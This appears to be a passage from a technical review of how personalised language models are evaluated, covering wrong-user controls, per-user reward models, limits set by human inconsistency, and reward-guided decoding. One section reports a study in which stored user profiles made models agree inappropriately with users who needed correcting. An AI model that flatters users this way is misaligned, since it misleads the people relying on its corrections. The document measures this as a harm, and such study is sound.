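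A small test on the film-tagging version of LaMP-2, with unseen users and a single training run, gave a different pattern. The model scored 50.0% with the user's own history, 50.1% with a similar user's, 50.3% with a synthetic one, 49.6% with a random user's and 45.1% with the history hidden. The user's own history raised the score by 4.9 points over hiding it, but a random user's history raised it by 4.5, so most of the gain came from having some history in the input, regardless of whose it was.

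### Invalid answers and missing effects

A changed history can also make a model answer in the wrong format. In the news experiment, an answer counted as valid only if it matched a category name exactly. Between 99.6% and 99.9% of answers were valid in each condition in the table above, so malformed answers don't explain the drops.

Checking validity also changed other results in the same study. On a set of 400 articles, a simpler version of the adapter scored 73.0% with evaluation code that didn't track validity and 77.5% with the corrected code. The main version scored 83.75% with both, so the faulty code had inflated its lead from 6.25 points to 10.75. For product ratings, the researchers put the histories as text into the untrained language model's prompt. The average error was 0.745 stars without a history, 1.032 with the user's own and 1.574 with a random user's. Most of the gap between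 the user's own history and a random user's came from answers that weren't usable ratings. Among answers within the one-to-five range, the error stayed between 0.67 and 0.72 in all three conditions.

The news result comes from one task, which LaMP's maintainers have since replaced, and it uses six articles per user from histories that are often much longer. On four other LaMP tasks, the trained adapter did about as well with a random user's history as with the right one. In rating prediction, for example, the error was 0.436 with the user's own history and 0.446 with a random user's. Romanova and colleagues don't settle whether the task, the measure or the training explains the small difference. The task probably doesn't, since Byrne and colleagues nearly halved the error on product ratings by putting retrieved examples in a prompt. If a wrong-user control shows no difference, the reason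 may be that the method can't use the user's data.

### Swapping single records

Some experiments replace individual records instead of whole histories. In *Understanding the Role of User Profile in the Personalization*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small model, Flan-T5-base, and put one past item in its prompt. They tested all four combinations of taking the item from the user or from anyone, and choosing it at random or for its relevance to the request. Relevant items from other people improved results on two of six LaMP tasks, film tags and scholarly titles, but made them worse than using no item on the other four. Relevant items from the user's own history helped on almost all tasks.

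This result supports personalisation more than the one on news categories does, but the control is also easier to beat. Wu and colleagues retrieved items that were relevant to the request, but did not match them to the item that the user's own history would have supplied. A user who always tags films in an unusual way will differ from a stranger who tagged a similar film, but so will a user who only watches one genre, and in that case the difference may again be in subject matter.

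Another experiment separated each item's input, such as a paper's abstract, from its output, such as the title the user gave it. Pairing the user's own titles with the wrong abstracts scored 0.428 on a measure of word overlap, against 0.421 for correct pairs. For film tags, replacing the inputs with more of the user's outputs raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.571 to 0.626. Ratings were the exception, presumably because a "4" means little without its review. The importance of outputs fits the finding that category names alone account for most of the gain on news.

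Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, matched records more closely. For each record in a prompt, they looked for three records by other users with similar content, relevance to the request, length and date. They deliberately did not match on what the user did, such as the tag or score, so a difference between the original and its replacements should mostly reflect the user's behaviour. The value that they assign to a record is

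$$\rho=\max(0,\Delta_{\text{own}})-\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\max(0,\Delta_k)$$

where $\Delta_{\text{own}}$ is the amount by which the user's record raises the log-probability of the correct output, and $\Delta_k$ is the amount by which the $k$-th replacement raises it from the same position in the prompt. If the user's record adds 0.05 and the replacements add 0.03, 0.01 and −0.02, the first term is 0.05 and the average of the others is 0.013, which leaves 0.037. A record that would help just as much if it came from anybody gets no credit.

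The next table shows what happened when they altered the records in the finished prompts, averaged over six LaMP tasks with Qwen3.5-9B.

| Records in the prompt | Gain in log-probability per token over no records | Share of the original gain |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 0.041 | 100% |
| Matched records from other users | 0.024 | 59% |
| The user's own, with the actions shuffled between records | 0.018 | 44% |
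| Records from random users | 0.012 | 29% |
| Another user's whole set of records | 0.005 | 12% |

Records from well-matched strangers thus provide more than half of the benefit, and the user's own records look more than three times as useful when they are compared with random strangers' records instead. Liu and colleagues found suitable matches for only 87.5% of the records, so the result leaves out the most unusual ones, which may be the most personal. They describe the result as the effect of replacing text for one fixed model, not as the causal effect of a person's preferences.

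The shuffled row seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that correct pairs are unnecessary. Shuffling removes more than half of the gain here, perhaps because a frozen model can learn how inputs and outputs go together only from the prompt. The six tasks also include ratings, where Wu and colleagues found that pairing does matter.

### When a similar user is the worst substitute

*PRIME* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2025) found that a more similar history does more damage, the opposite of what the news experiment suggests. It used Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own opinions and publicly mark the replies that changed their minds. The system has to pick out such a reply from dozens of others. PRIME trains an adapter on each author's past discussions and makes the model reason about the author before it answers.

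One test replaced each author's written profile and adapter with those of another author, who was the most similar, similar, of middling similarity or dissimilar. Both language models tested performed best with the author's own profile and adapter. Performance fell most steeply with those of similar authors and partly recovered with those of dissimilar ones.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that similar authors may write about the same issues but find different arguments convincing. With a similar author's adapter, PRIME would then confidently apply the wrong preferences. A very different author's adapter would have little bearing on the post, so the model would rely on its general knowledge. This is plausible, and it would explain the contrast with news, where the answer is itself a topic and someone with the same topics supplies much of it. When the answer depends on what persuades a person,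 shared topics may only make the wrong preferences seem relevant.

The evidence is limited to 133 posts by 41 authors. Swapping the adapter changes the model's weights as well as its input, so the test compares one author's trained model with another's. PRIME still beat the non-personalised model when it used a dissimilar author's profile, which Zhang and colleagues credit to the reasoning step. If they are right, part of PRIME's lead over that baseline does not come from the author's history, and the performance gap between using the author's own profile and a dissimilar one is a better guide to what the history contributes.

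### Changing the profile and the conversation separately

Deployed assistants may read both a stored profile and earlier conversations, and replacing both at once can't show which one matters. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, varied the two separately in a study of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they need correcting. They sent 14 language models 3,298 messages, each written for one of 953 invented people. An automatic grader measured how often a model endorsed a claim it should have challenged.

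| Profile before the message | Conversation before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The right person's | None | +6.97 points |
| Someone else's | None | Little change |
| None | Long technical conversation | −1.45 points |
| None | Conversations that reveal a persona | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| The right person's | Long technical conversation | +2.42 points |
| The right person's | The right person's conversation | +3.53 points |

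The technical conversation consists of science, mathematics and coding questions unrelated to the person. It controls for length, just as a random history controls for having any history. Conversations that reveal a persona make models more agreeable, even when the persona is someone else's. The technical conversation has a small negative effect, which shows that a long prompt alone does not cause the increase.

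The profile's contribution depends on what else is in the prompt. It adds 6.97 points alone, 3.87 after the technical conversation and 1.82 after a conversation with the same person. Some of that decline must come from distance, since 32,000 tokens separate the profile from the message. The rest may come from overlap, as with adapters and retrieved examples on film tags, because much of the profile's information is already in the conversation.

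The matched profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 and 21.4 points, while a stranger's profile had almost no effect. This result clearly passes a wrong-user control even though the effect is harmful, because the control only measures whether a system responds to the person. Evaluators need a separate measure of whether the response is an improvement.

The comparison between the two profiles also has the weakness Romanova and colleagues identified. Each message targets a particular persona, so usually only the right profile is about the same subject as the message. The study has no condition with a similar persona's profile, so the 6.97 points may partly reflect the profile's relevance to the message.

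### Training a system to decline

The same comparisons can help teach a system, during training, when to leave the history out. In ENOUGH, a method from Liu and colleagues, a small controller adds past records to the prompt one at a time and decides when to stop. If it stops before adding any, the language model answers with no user data.

To train the controller, the researchers compare the likelihood of the correct output given many possible sets of records with its likelihood given no records. They reward a set for outperforming the empty prompt and for containing records that outperform their matched replacements, and they subtract a penalty for length. A set that does worse than the empty prompt gets no credit for being personal, even if other people's records would have done worse. This fixes a flaw in the random-user control, where the user's own history can look good because a stranger's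 is so damaging.

The option to decline matters because user data often make individual outputs worse. Including five retrieved records in every prompt produced worse output than including none for 23.2% of requests, and including ten did so for 31.7%. The controller reduced this share to 15.0%. It declined more often for users with short histories (26.6% of requests) than for those with long ones (8.3%). In a controlled test where none of the available records was useful, it declined every time.

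In ENOUGH, removing the credit for matched replacements lowered output quality, so the wrong-user comparison seems useful for training as well as evaluation. But training MUSE's instruction on mismatched users made no detectable difference on new users. ENOUGH compares individual records within one prompt, which provides a much finer signal than the overall scores of 40 training users used in MUSE.

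### When a similar user shares the preference

Two users with similar histories may like the same things. If they do, replacing one user's history with the other's works well because the replacement contains real information about the user's preferences. A small performance gap between the two histories is therefore not evidence that the personalisation method failed.

The objection is sound. Suppose half of all users always prefer long answers, half always prefer short ones, and a method identifies the right group perfectly from a user's history. It scores 100% with either the user's own history or that of a similar user from the same group, so the gap is zero. A trained no-history model can't tell the groups apart and scores 50%. The method is as personalised as it could be, but only the comparison with the no-history model shows this.

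When a user's own history gives only slightly better results than a similar user's, the gain over a trained no-history model helps explain why. If that gain is also small, the history adds little. If it is large, the method has learned preferences that groups of people share. In *From Personal to Collective*, Wang, Wu and colleagues argue that good personalisation should draw on such shared patterns, since modelling each person alone works poorly for users with short histories. In Zollo and colleagues' simulation, relevant examples from similar users slightly outperformed the user's own.

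On the news task, the evidence for this defence is mixed. When Romanova and colleagues gave the histories as text to the untrained language model, accuracy was 60.7% without a history, 63.9% with a similar user's and 66.2% with the user's own, so a similar user's history produced more than half of the gain. In the trained system, however, accuracy was lower with a similar user's history (75.8%) than with no history (77.1%), so any preferences the two users shared did not make up for their differences. For unseen users, this defence is not yet enough to support the result, because the gain over a hidden history is also too small to distinguish from zero and nobody has measured the gain over a trained no-history model.

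The objection doesn't apply to film tags. A random user's history did about as well there as a similar user's, and random users have no special reason to share the user's taste.

Similarity of text is a poor proxy for similarity of taste. A sharper control would use two groups of donors with histories on the user's topics, one that mostly agreed with the user on items both had judged and one that mostly disagreed. A method that had learned only topics would do equally well with either group. A method that had learned preferences should do slightly worse with the donors who agree than with the user's own history, and much worse with those who disagree. PRIME's performance may have fallen steeply with similar authors because those authors happened to have different preferences from the user.

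## Separate models for each user and the most that adaptation could gain

A method can pass all of these controls and still beat the pooled model by only half a point. To judge whether that is a good result, evaluators also need estimates of the most that adaptation could gain.

An oracle is a system that receives the information an adaptation method has to infer. This may be the user's true description, as in Singh and colleagues' Roleplay test, or the user's reward function. The oracle in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) uses the reward function to pick the best response for the user from a fixed pool of candidates, while another baseline picks one at random. Real methods should score between the two. The oracle's score is an upper limit only for methods that choose from the same pool, since a response outside it might suit the user better.

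An oracle such as Ma and colleagues' model with the true rubric may also have information that can't be inferred from any user's history. For real people, researchers have neither a true description nor a known reward function, so they can instead use a model trained on the user's data alone, or estimate an upper limit from how consistently the user answers.

### Models trained on one user

A per-user model doesn't have to fit conflicting preferences from different people. Given unlimited data, it would learn everything about its user that its architecture can represent. It is a weak baseline when data is scarce, because it has to learn the whole task from a few pairs, including things it could have learned from anyone's data, such as that a summary should be accurate.

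In the earlier comparison of personal and global directions, the global direction's error, $D$, stays the same however much data the user supplies, while the personal direction's error, $N$, shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of pairs. If the two are equal at 50 pairs, $N$ is about five times $D$ at 10 pairs and a tenth of $D$ at 500. A separate model can therefore be much worse than pooling for a new user and much better for a heavy user.

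*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* compares PReF with per-user reward models on 84 users simulated by a language model, each with two traits, such as a preference for short responses. The per-user models did poorly with few answers from each user, and PReF matched them with about 1/25 as much data. PReF's lead over the pooled model is more informative, because a per-user model trained on ten answers is easy to beat. That lead was 10% to 15% on a measure of how well the rewards separate preferred from rejected responses. The researchers built all the users from seven attributes, so a few shared basis rewards could describe everyone, and the factor of 25 may not hold for real people.

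*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) recommends the same compromise, in which all users share many parameters and each user has far fewer of their own. A central system can then train the shared parameters, which takes a lot of data and computing, while fitting each user's own parameters takes little of either.

### Eight methods on three datasets

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu et al., 2025) reports the most complete test of per-user reward models. For the TL;DR dataset, it uses the five annotators with the most labels, though other papers divide the data differently.

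| | P-SOUPS | TL;DR | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 simulated | 5 annotators | 8 reward models |
| Samples | 53,000 | 179,000 | 333,000 |
| Pairs with any disagreement | 100% | 49% | 87% |
| Pairs on which at least 30% of users oppose the majority | 98% | 27% | 16% |
| A user's agreement with the majority vote | 51–59% | 81–87% | 33–93% |

The users of P-SOUPS disagree about everything because its creators gave them opposite preferences.

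Dong and colleagues tested eight methods, including VPL, GPO and an untuned reward model. They also tested a pooled model, per-user models and a "conditional" model, which is given the user's identifier before the prompt. Personalised reward modelling (PRM), which comes from the same paper as personalised DPO, learns a vector for each user. Its loss is a weighted sum of the errors from predicting with that vector and with a generic one. The last method, retrieval few-shot, gives a language model the user's three most similar past pairs. The table shows reward accuracy with 1,000 training samples and with the largest number tested (100,000 for PersonalLLM, 35,000 for TL;DR and 50,000 for P-SOUPS).

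| Method | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned reward model | 62% | 65% | 51% |
| Retrieval few-shot | 50 / 51% | 48 / 49% | 50 / 48% |
| Pooled | 68 / 74% | 59 / 64% | 50 / 49% |
| Conditional | 71 / 72% | 59 / 61% | 51 / 50% |
| VPL | 68 / 74% | 60 / 64% | 57 / 62% |
| GPO | 72 / 81% | 50 / 59% | 49 / 51% |
| Per-user | 74 / 86% | 56 / 62% | 74 / 80% |
| PRM | 74 / 88% | 57 / 68% | 55 / 86% |

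With the most data, per-user models beat the pooled model by 12 points on PersonalLLM and 31 on P-SOUPS, and they beat every method except PRM on both. On TL;DR, the only dataset with human choices, they do worse than the pooled model and the untuned one, which had no training on TL;DR.

Sharing data across users, as PRM does, adds 2 to 6 points to the per-user accuracy when data are plentiful. PRM's higher scores show that the per-user model trained on the full dataset is not an upper bound, even with 100,000 samples, although Dong and colleagues elsewhere call it a theoretical one. But with 1,000 samples on P-SOUPS, PRM trails the per-user models by 19 points, presumably because its shared part averages users with opposing preferences together until there is enough data to distinguish them.

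A thousand samples is still a lot. Even if they were split evenly among all the users, each would have at least 125, while unseen users in Lee and colleagues' version of PRISM have fewer than ten pairs for adaptation. The results therefore support per-user models as a strong baseline for people with long histories, but don't show how well they would work for most others.

Retrieval few-shot scores at about chance in every case. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the language model, LLaMA-2-7B, being too weak to learn preferences from examples. An untuned reward model reaches 62% on PersonalLLM with no user data, so the prompted model was failing at the task itself, and beating this baseline doesn't show that a method uses examples well.

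For new users, Dong and colleagues gave each method 30, 100 or 300 pairs from PersonalLLM. The pooled model scored 74%. Borrowing the reward model of the most similar existing user gave 73% to 75%, and training the pooled model further on the new user's pairs gave 71% to 73%. GPO reached 83% with 30 pairs and 85% with 100, level with per-user models trained on the full data. They did not test a per-user model trained from scratch on the same 30 to 300 pairs, which is the kind a new user could have. GPO's success may depend on PersonalLLM's simulated users, since it scored only 51% on P-SOUPS with 50,000 samples.

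### The user who opposes the majority

One of the eight PersonalLLM users agrees with the majority on only 33% of pairs. For this user, the pooled model scores 35%, PRM 57% and the per-user model 71%. Over all eight users, PRM averages 84% and the per-user model 81%, so sharing data helped most users but hurt this one. GPO does best for the minority user, at 81%, but falls just below chance for two others. VPL's accuracies are identical to the pooled model's for all eight users, so either its predictions did not depend on the user or the table repeats a row.

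Reversing all of the pooled model's predictions would have scored 65% for the minority user, eight points more than PRM. This takes only one number per user, a weight on the pooled reward that can be negative. It would be an easy baseline to add wherever some users consistently oppose the rest.

### Losses in safety and reasoning

Dong and colleagues also fine-tuned a pre-trained reward model on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of general chat, safety and reasoning. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 92% on safety and 84% on reasoning.

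| Further training on | Safety, pooled / per-user | Reasoning, pooled / per-user |
|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 83 / 88% | 75 / 83% |
| TL;DR | 87 / 93% | 83 / 84% |
| P-SOUPS | 70 / 82% | 58 / 77% |

They call the losses a "personalization tax" and put them at up to 20%. But the pooled model, which has no information about individual users, loses more than the per-user models in every row. On P-SOUPS it loses 22 points on safety and 26 on reasoning, while the per-user models lose 10 and 7. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from training on these preferences at all, and anyone comparing the model only before and after personalisation would have wrongly attributed it to personalisation.

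### The limit set by people's own inconsistency

Suppose a user has a stable preference between two responses but departs from it with probability $e$, independently each time, where $e$ is below one half. If researchers ask the same question twice, the answers agree when both follow the preference or both depart from it, so the probability of agreement is

$$a=(1-e)^2+e^2$$

A predictor that knows the stable preference is right with probability $1-e$. Predicting the opposite is right with probability $e$, which is lower, and switching between the two gives something in between. No predictor can therefore exceed $1-e$, however much data it has. Solving for $e$ gives this ceiling in terms of the agreement, which researchers can measure:

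$$1-e=\frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

With $e=0.1$, the user repeats 82% of choices and the ceiling is 90%. Treating 82% as the ceiling would underestimate it by 8 percentage points.

Now let a share $p$ of users hold the majority preference. As in the derivation for pooled models, the best population-level model always predicts that preference. It is right when a majority user follows their preference or a minority user departs from theirs, so

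$$A_{\text{pop}}=p(1-e)+(1-p)e,\qquad (1-e)-A_{\text{pop}}=(1-p)(1-2e)$$

The second expression is the room for personalisation. With $p=0.7$ and $e=0.1$, the population-level model reaches $0.63+0.03=0.66$, so the room is 0.24. It would be 0.30 if the users were perfectly consistent, 0.18 with $e=0.2$, and zero if they answered at random. Simulated users who never contradict themselves therefore make the possible gain look larger than it would be for people with the same tastes.

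Recommender system researchers have long suspected a limit of this kind. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (Jasberg and Sizov, 2017) models the point at which variability in people's own ratings stops predictions from getting much more accurate.

Direct measurements for language models are rare. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two replies to each query from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to memories about them and one without. Ten participants repeated 75 choices after three days.

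| First choice | Same response preferred again | Ceiling from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 73.9% | 85% |
| Slightly better | 58.6% | 71% |
| All | 68.0% | 80% |

The overall figure corresponds to $e=0.2$, but this estimate is rough. With 75 independent choices, the 95% interval would run from about 57% to 78% for agreement and from about 68% to 87% for the ceiling. The study also seems to count a second answer of "about the same" as a disagreement, which makes people look less consistent than the two-way formula assumes.

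The formula overestimates the ceiling when some questions are harder than others. If a user is perfectly consistent on half the questions and answers at random on the rest, agreement and the best possible accuracy are both 75%, but the formula gives 85%. In general, if $z=1-2e$ for each question, then agreement is the average of $(1+z^2)/2$ and the ceiling is the average of $(1+z)/2$. Since $z$ lies between 0 and 1, the true ceiling is at least the agreement and at most the formula's value.

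That puts the ceiling for strong preferences between 74% and 85%. The same study's reward model, which rates how a reply uses the person's memories, predicts strong preferences with 72.8% accuracy. If the ten participants are typical, the most any further method could add is between 1 and 12 points.

Some choices may not reflect a stable preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often answer only because the task requires it, or form a preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant. Departures may then depend on the wording or order of the responses rather than being random. A predictor that sees the order could exceed $1-e$ by learning how order affects choices, without knowing any more about the user's taste.

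Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, shows that people can be weakly attached to such choices. Fifty participants chose between pairs of responses, then were sometimes shown the response they had rejected as if they had picked it and asked to justify it. They failed to notice the swap in 91% of 200 trials. This rate does not measure $e$, because someone who misses the swap might still make the original choice if asked again.

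### How much room TL;DR leaves

Dong and colleagues also define the room for personalisation as the gap between a non-personalised model's accuracy and users' consistency. They have no repeated choices for TL;DR from which to measure consistency, so they suggest that it probably does not exceed 0.9. They base this on the values of Cronbach's alpha that psychologists consider desirable for surveys, but alpha measures how strongly answers to related questions correlate, not how likely a person is to follow a preference.

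They read the annotators' high agreement with the majority vote, 81% to 87%, as a sign of limited potential. With five annotators, however, each one's own vote helps to form the majority. If all five judged every pair, the published disagreement figures imply that 51% of pairs were unanimous, 22% split four to one and 27% split three to two. Average agreement with the majority is then

$$0.51\times 1+0.22\times 0.8+0.27\times 0.6=0.85$$

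which fits the reported range. Now compare each annotator with the majority of the other four, counting a tie as half. Nothing changes for unanimous and four-to-one pairs. On a three-to-two pair, the two dissenters face three votes to one against them, and each of the other three faces a tie, so agreement there falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The average drops to 77%. Even five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time.

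The best possible pooled model for such annotators would probably score between 77% and 85%. The lower figure relies on only four votes to find the majority view, and the higher one includes the vote it is meant to predict. If the ceiling were 90%, personalisation could add at most 5 to 13 points over that model. The gap between the actual pooled model's 64% and the ceiling is 26 points, but a better pooled model could close at least half of it without any user data.

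The possible gain from adaptation could even be zero. Suppose the annotators have no personal tastes. On 60% of pairs they all share one preference, though each goes against it 4% of the time, and on the other 40% they all choose at random. The expected split is then 51% unanimous, 23% four to one and 26% three to two, almost exactly what the published figures imply. A pooled model could reach the 78% ceiling without adapting to anyone. Disagreement between annotators therefore doesn't prove that they want different things. PRM's four-point lead over the pooled model is better evidence that they do, and asking the annotators to repeat some of their choices would show how much of their disagreement is inconsistency.

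### Individual rankings in Chatbot Arena

Sparse votes cause a similar problem when researchers rank language models separately for each person. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked up to 20 models for each of the 115 Chatbot Arena users, out of 13,383 users, who had cast at least 25 votes. It then correlated each user's ranking with the ranking from everybody's votes. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

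Gârbacea and colleagues calculated each user's ranking of the models in two ways. The first used Elo, a rating system from chess that starts every model at the same rating and moves it by up to 32 points after each comparison. Users' Elo rankings had an average correlation of 0.43 with the overall Elo ranking. With the second method, Bradley-Terry scores fitted to each user's votes, the average correlation was 0.04, and 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. The researchers conclude that overall rankings are actively misleading for most users.

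The sparseness of the votes could explain much of this. The users sent 59 queries each on average, and with one vote per query and two models per vote, each of 20 models appears about six times. Suppose that everyone has identical tastes and that the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 0.15. A win rate estimated from $m$ comparisons has a variance of about $0.25/m$, so its correlation with the true win rate is roughly

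$$\frac{0.15}{\sqrt{0.15^2+0.25/m}}$$

This is 0.59 with six comparisons per model and 0.43 with 2.5 comparisons per model, the average for someone with 25 votes. Individual Elo ratings would probably give lower correlations, because they also depend on the order of the votes and the strength of the opponents. An average correlation of 0.43 is therefore about what one might see if everyone had the same taste, although the exact figure depends on the assumed spread of win rates.

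The Bradley-Terry result must depend heavily on the method of calculation, since the same votes give a correlation of 0.43 with Elo. When a model has won all its comparisons with a user, its best-fitting Bradley-Terry strength is infinite, so one lucky win can place it above a model with five wins out of six. There should still be some positive correlation, because good models win more often. The way the software handles such cases may also have added noise. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest instead that Elo smooths individual rankings towards the aggregate. But a user's Elo ratings start equal and change only with that user's votes, so any smoothing is towards a tie between all models.

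They also predicted users' ratings from the topics and style of their queries. The error was 35% lower than with the average ranking for Elo, and 12% lower for Bradley-Terry. This would be evidence of real differences between users, but the test had only 18 users, and the researchers chose the networks by their error on those same 18. A more direct check would be to split each user's votes in half and see whether one half predicts the other better than another user's votes do. Simulating votes from the overall ranking, with each user's actual match-ups, would show how low the correlations fall by chance. The main text of the paper reports neither check.

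### How varied the users must be

Even where there is room for personalisation, methods such as LoRe and PReF have to learn the shared basis rewards from the available users. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, asks how varied those users must be. A sufficient condition is that the matrix

$$G=\mathbb{E}[w_u w_u^{\top}]$$

has full rank, where $w_u$ holds user $u$'s weights on the basis rewards. Take two basis rewards, for brevity and formality. If half the users care only about brevity and half only about formality, $G$ has 0.5 in each diagonal position and zeros elsewhere, so its rank is two. If every user gives both a weight of 1, all the entries of $G$ are 1 and its rank is only one. Choices then reveal only the sum of the two rewards, and the model cannot tell what to offer a newcomer who wants short, casual replies. With $J$ basis rewards, full rank needs at least $J$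 users whose weights are linearly independent. Kang's exact condition is weaker, because the weights need to cover only those directions that can change which response is best.

Users can meet this diversity condition without disagreeing. With a single basis reward, it holds even if every user has the same positive weight, in which case personalisation can gain nothing.

Kang measures success by regret, the shortfall in reward from not choosing the user's best response. If the condition holds, the total regret of a learner that simply acts on its current estimates stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. If the condition fails, total regret for a broad class of learners grows at least logarithmically with the number of interactions. Both results assume that each user's best response beats the next by some minimum margin.

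It is less clear whether diversity is necessary in this setting. The proof of bounded regret uses diversity to show that any model with noticeable regret must fit the choices measurably worse than the true model does. Kang's theorem for learning from stored data obtains the same gap from the general assumptions alone. If that is right, the diversity condition can never fail under those assumptions, and the lower bound applies to no cases. This makes sense intuitively, because the theorems cover a fixed set of users who keep returning, and each person's own choices would eventually be enough to learn that person's preferences. Diversity should matter most for new users, whom the theorems do not cover.

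The simulations do not settle the question, because the online test uses only a case that satisfies the condition. In that test, regret levels off within the first 200,000 of 400,000 rounds. With ten simulated users, that is up to 20,000 choices per user, whereas a per-user model is still a weak baseline when it has only a few dozen.

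## How the measure and the judge change which system wins

A method that ranks existing responses well may generate responses no better than those of its baselines. Win rates compare newly generated responses, but they depend on the judge. The judge may have the user's profile in its prompt, have no information about the user, or be the same reward model used to produce one of the two responses.

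### Four measures and their baselines

| Measure | What it compares | Baselines that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward accuracy | The rewards of the user's chosen and rejected responses | A pooled reward model with the same backbone, and an off-the-shelf one |
| Policy accuracy | The same two responses, by the score that steers generation | The language model's own probabilities, a pooled reward model in the same decoder, and few-shot prompting |
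| Similarity to the user's text | New text and what the user wrote | Text written without user data, and text from retrieval few-shot |
| Win rate | Two new texts | The best non-personalised system and few-shot prompting, each compared directly |

A paper that reports only reward accuracy can easily leave out few-shot prompting, the easiest baseline to set up, because a prompted language model has no reward model.

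Similarity needs a text that the user wrote, such as the title of a paper. The usual measure, ROUGE-1, counts shared words. If the generated title has $g$ words, the user's title has $h$, and they share $m$, the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-1}=100\times\frac{2m}{g+h}$$

For two ten-word titles, each shared word adds 10 points. BERTScore compares embeddings instead, so a synonym also earns some credit.

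Chat users rarely write the reply they want. Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTrace*, therefore measure whether a new reply $y$ is closer to the response that the user chose, $c^+$, than to any of the rejected responses $C^-$:

$$RA(y)=S(y,c^+)-\max_{c\in C^-}S(y,c)$$

$S$ is a similarity score from embeddings or from a language model. The right baseline for this measure is a reply written without the user's history and scored in the same way, because zero is not always neutral. A reply unrelated to the user's taste should average about zero against one rejected response, but below zero against several, because the closest of several is usually more similar to the reply than a single one would be. On PersonaMem-v2, a dataset of simulated users with several rejected responses per choice, every method scored below zero.

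The best-performing version of HyperTrace depends on the measure. The method keeps five written hypotheses about what a user wants and reweights them after each choice. On 50 PRISM users, the full version predicted choices best, with 61.4% accuracy. Without the step that skips uninformative turns, accuracy fell to 50.5%, but the inferred profile matched the user's survey answers most closely. Without the step that gradually merges each session into long-term memory, the similarity score was highest, at 0.110 compared with 0.074 for the full version.

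### Reward-guided decoding

Training a separate policy for every user is expensive. Reward-guided decoding leaves the language model unchanged and uses the user's reward model while the text is being written. At each step, the language model proposes its most likely next tokens, and the reward model scores the text so far with each of them added. A candidate token $v$ that follows the text $y_{<t}$ gets the score

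$$\text{score}(v)=\log\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})+\lambda\,r_u(x,y_{<t},v)$$

where $\pi$ is the language model and $\lambda$ the weight of the reward. The system writes the token with the highest score, then repeats the process.

Suppose the language model gives "Certainly" a probability of 60% and "Sure" 30%, and the user's reward for "Sure" is higher by 1. The log-probability of "Certainly" is higher by 0.69. With a reward weight of $\lambda=0.5$, the system still writes "Certainly", and with $\lambda=1$ it writes "Sure". The weight has to be large enough for the reward to change the output, but too large a weight can override the language model's probabilities and make the text read badly.

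Some versions sample the next token with probability proportional to $\pi e^{\lambda r}$ instead of taking the best one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) contrasts this family with methods such as best-of-N, which apply the reward only to complete responses. The contrast matters because ordinary Bradley-Terry training also uses complete responses, so it doesn't determine the reward of a partial response.

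For policy accuracy, researchers add up this score over all the tokens in each response. This measure tests the reward and the language model together, but still on text the system did not generate.

### Reward accuracy against policy accuracy

In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward accuracy predicts the results of reward-guided decoding. They trained small reward models with the methods described earlier, adapted them to unseen users (31 on TL;DR and 139 on PRISM), and used them to guide language models of several sizes. They also tried per-user networks, which give each user a separate small network on a shared backbone. The policy accuracies below are for the largest language model tested on each dataset, with 1.7 billion parameters for TL;DR and 7 billion for PRISM.

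| Reward model | TL;DR, reward / policy | PRISM, reward / policy, one pair per user | PRISM, reward, all test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (language model alone) | – / 64.6% | – | – |
| Pooled | 73.7 / 60.3% | 77.9 / 64.5% | 64.5% |
| PAL | 87.0% / – | 70.7% / – | 62.5% |
| LoRe | 82.6 / 81.0% | 66.0 / 57.6% | 56.5% |
| LoRe, alternating training | – | 67.2 / 57.1% | 60.3% |
| PReF | 65.3 / 49.7% | 74.3 / 59.2% | 62.7% |
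| VPL | 68.7 / 60.7% | 68.4 / 63.8% | 60.3% |
| Per-user networks | 76.8 / 55.1% | 52.8 / 58.0% | 49.7% |
| Per-user networks, averaged | 77.8 / 52.9% | 60.4 / 56.4% | 49.1% |

(PAL does not support reward-guided decoding.)

On TL;DR, PAL, LoRe and both versions of the per-user networks beat the pooled model on reward accuracy, but only LoRe keeps a clear lead on policy accuracy. The averaged per-user networks are 4 points ahead of the pooled model on reward accuracy but 7 points behind it on policy accuracy, where they also do worse than the language model with no reward.

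Part of that shortfall may come from how the paper handles length. In its formulas, the language model's own score is an average over tokens, whereas the reward-guided score is a sum. Suppose a ten-token response has an average log-probability of −2 and a six-token response has an average of −3. The average favours the longer response, but the sums, −20 and −18, favour the shorter one.

The TL;DR results hint at how much this matters. Two alternative pooled reward models had reward accuracies of 54% and 39%, yet both had a policy accuracy of 53.1% with the smallest language model. Tuning $\lambda$ probably gave these poor rewards almost no weight, which left only the language model's summed score. The same language model scored 62.0% when its score was averaged instead. With the two larger models the gap was at most about 2 points, so length cannot explain everything. Using the reward-guided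 score with $\lambda=0$ as a baseline would separate the two effects.

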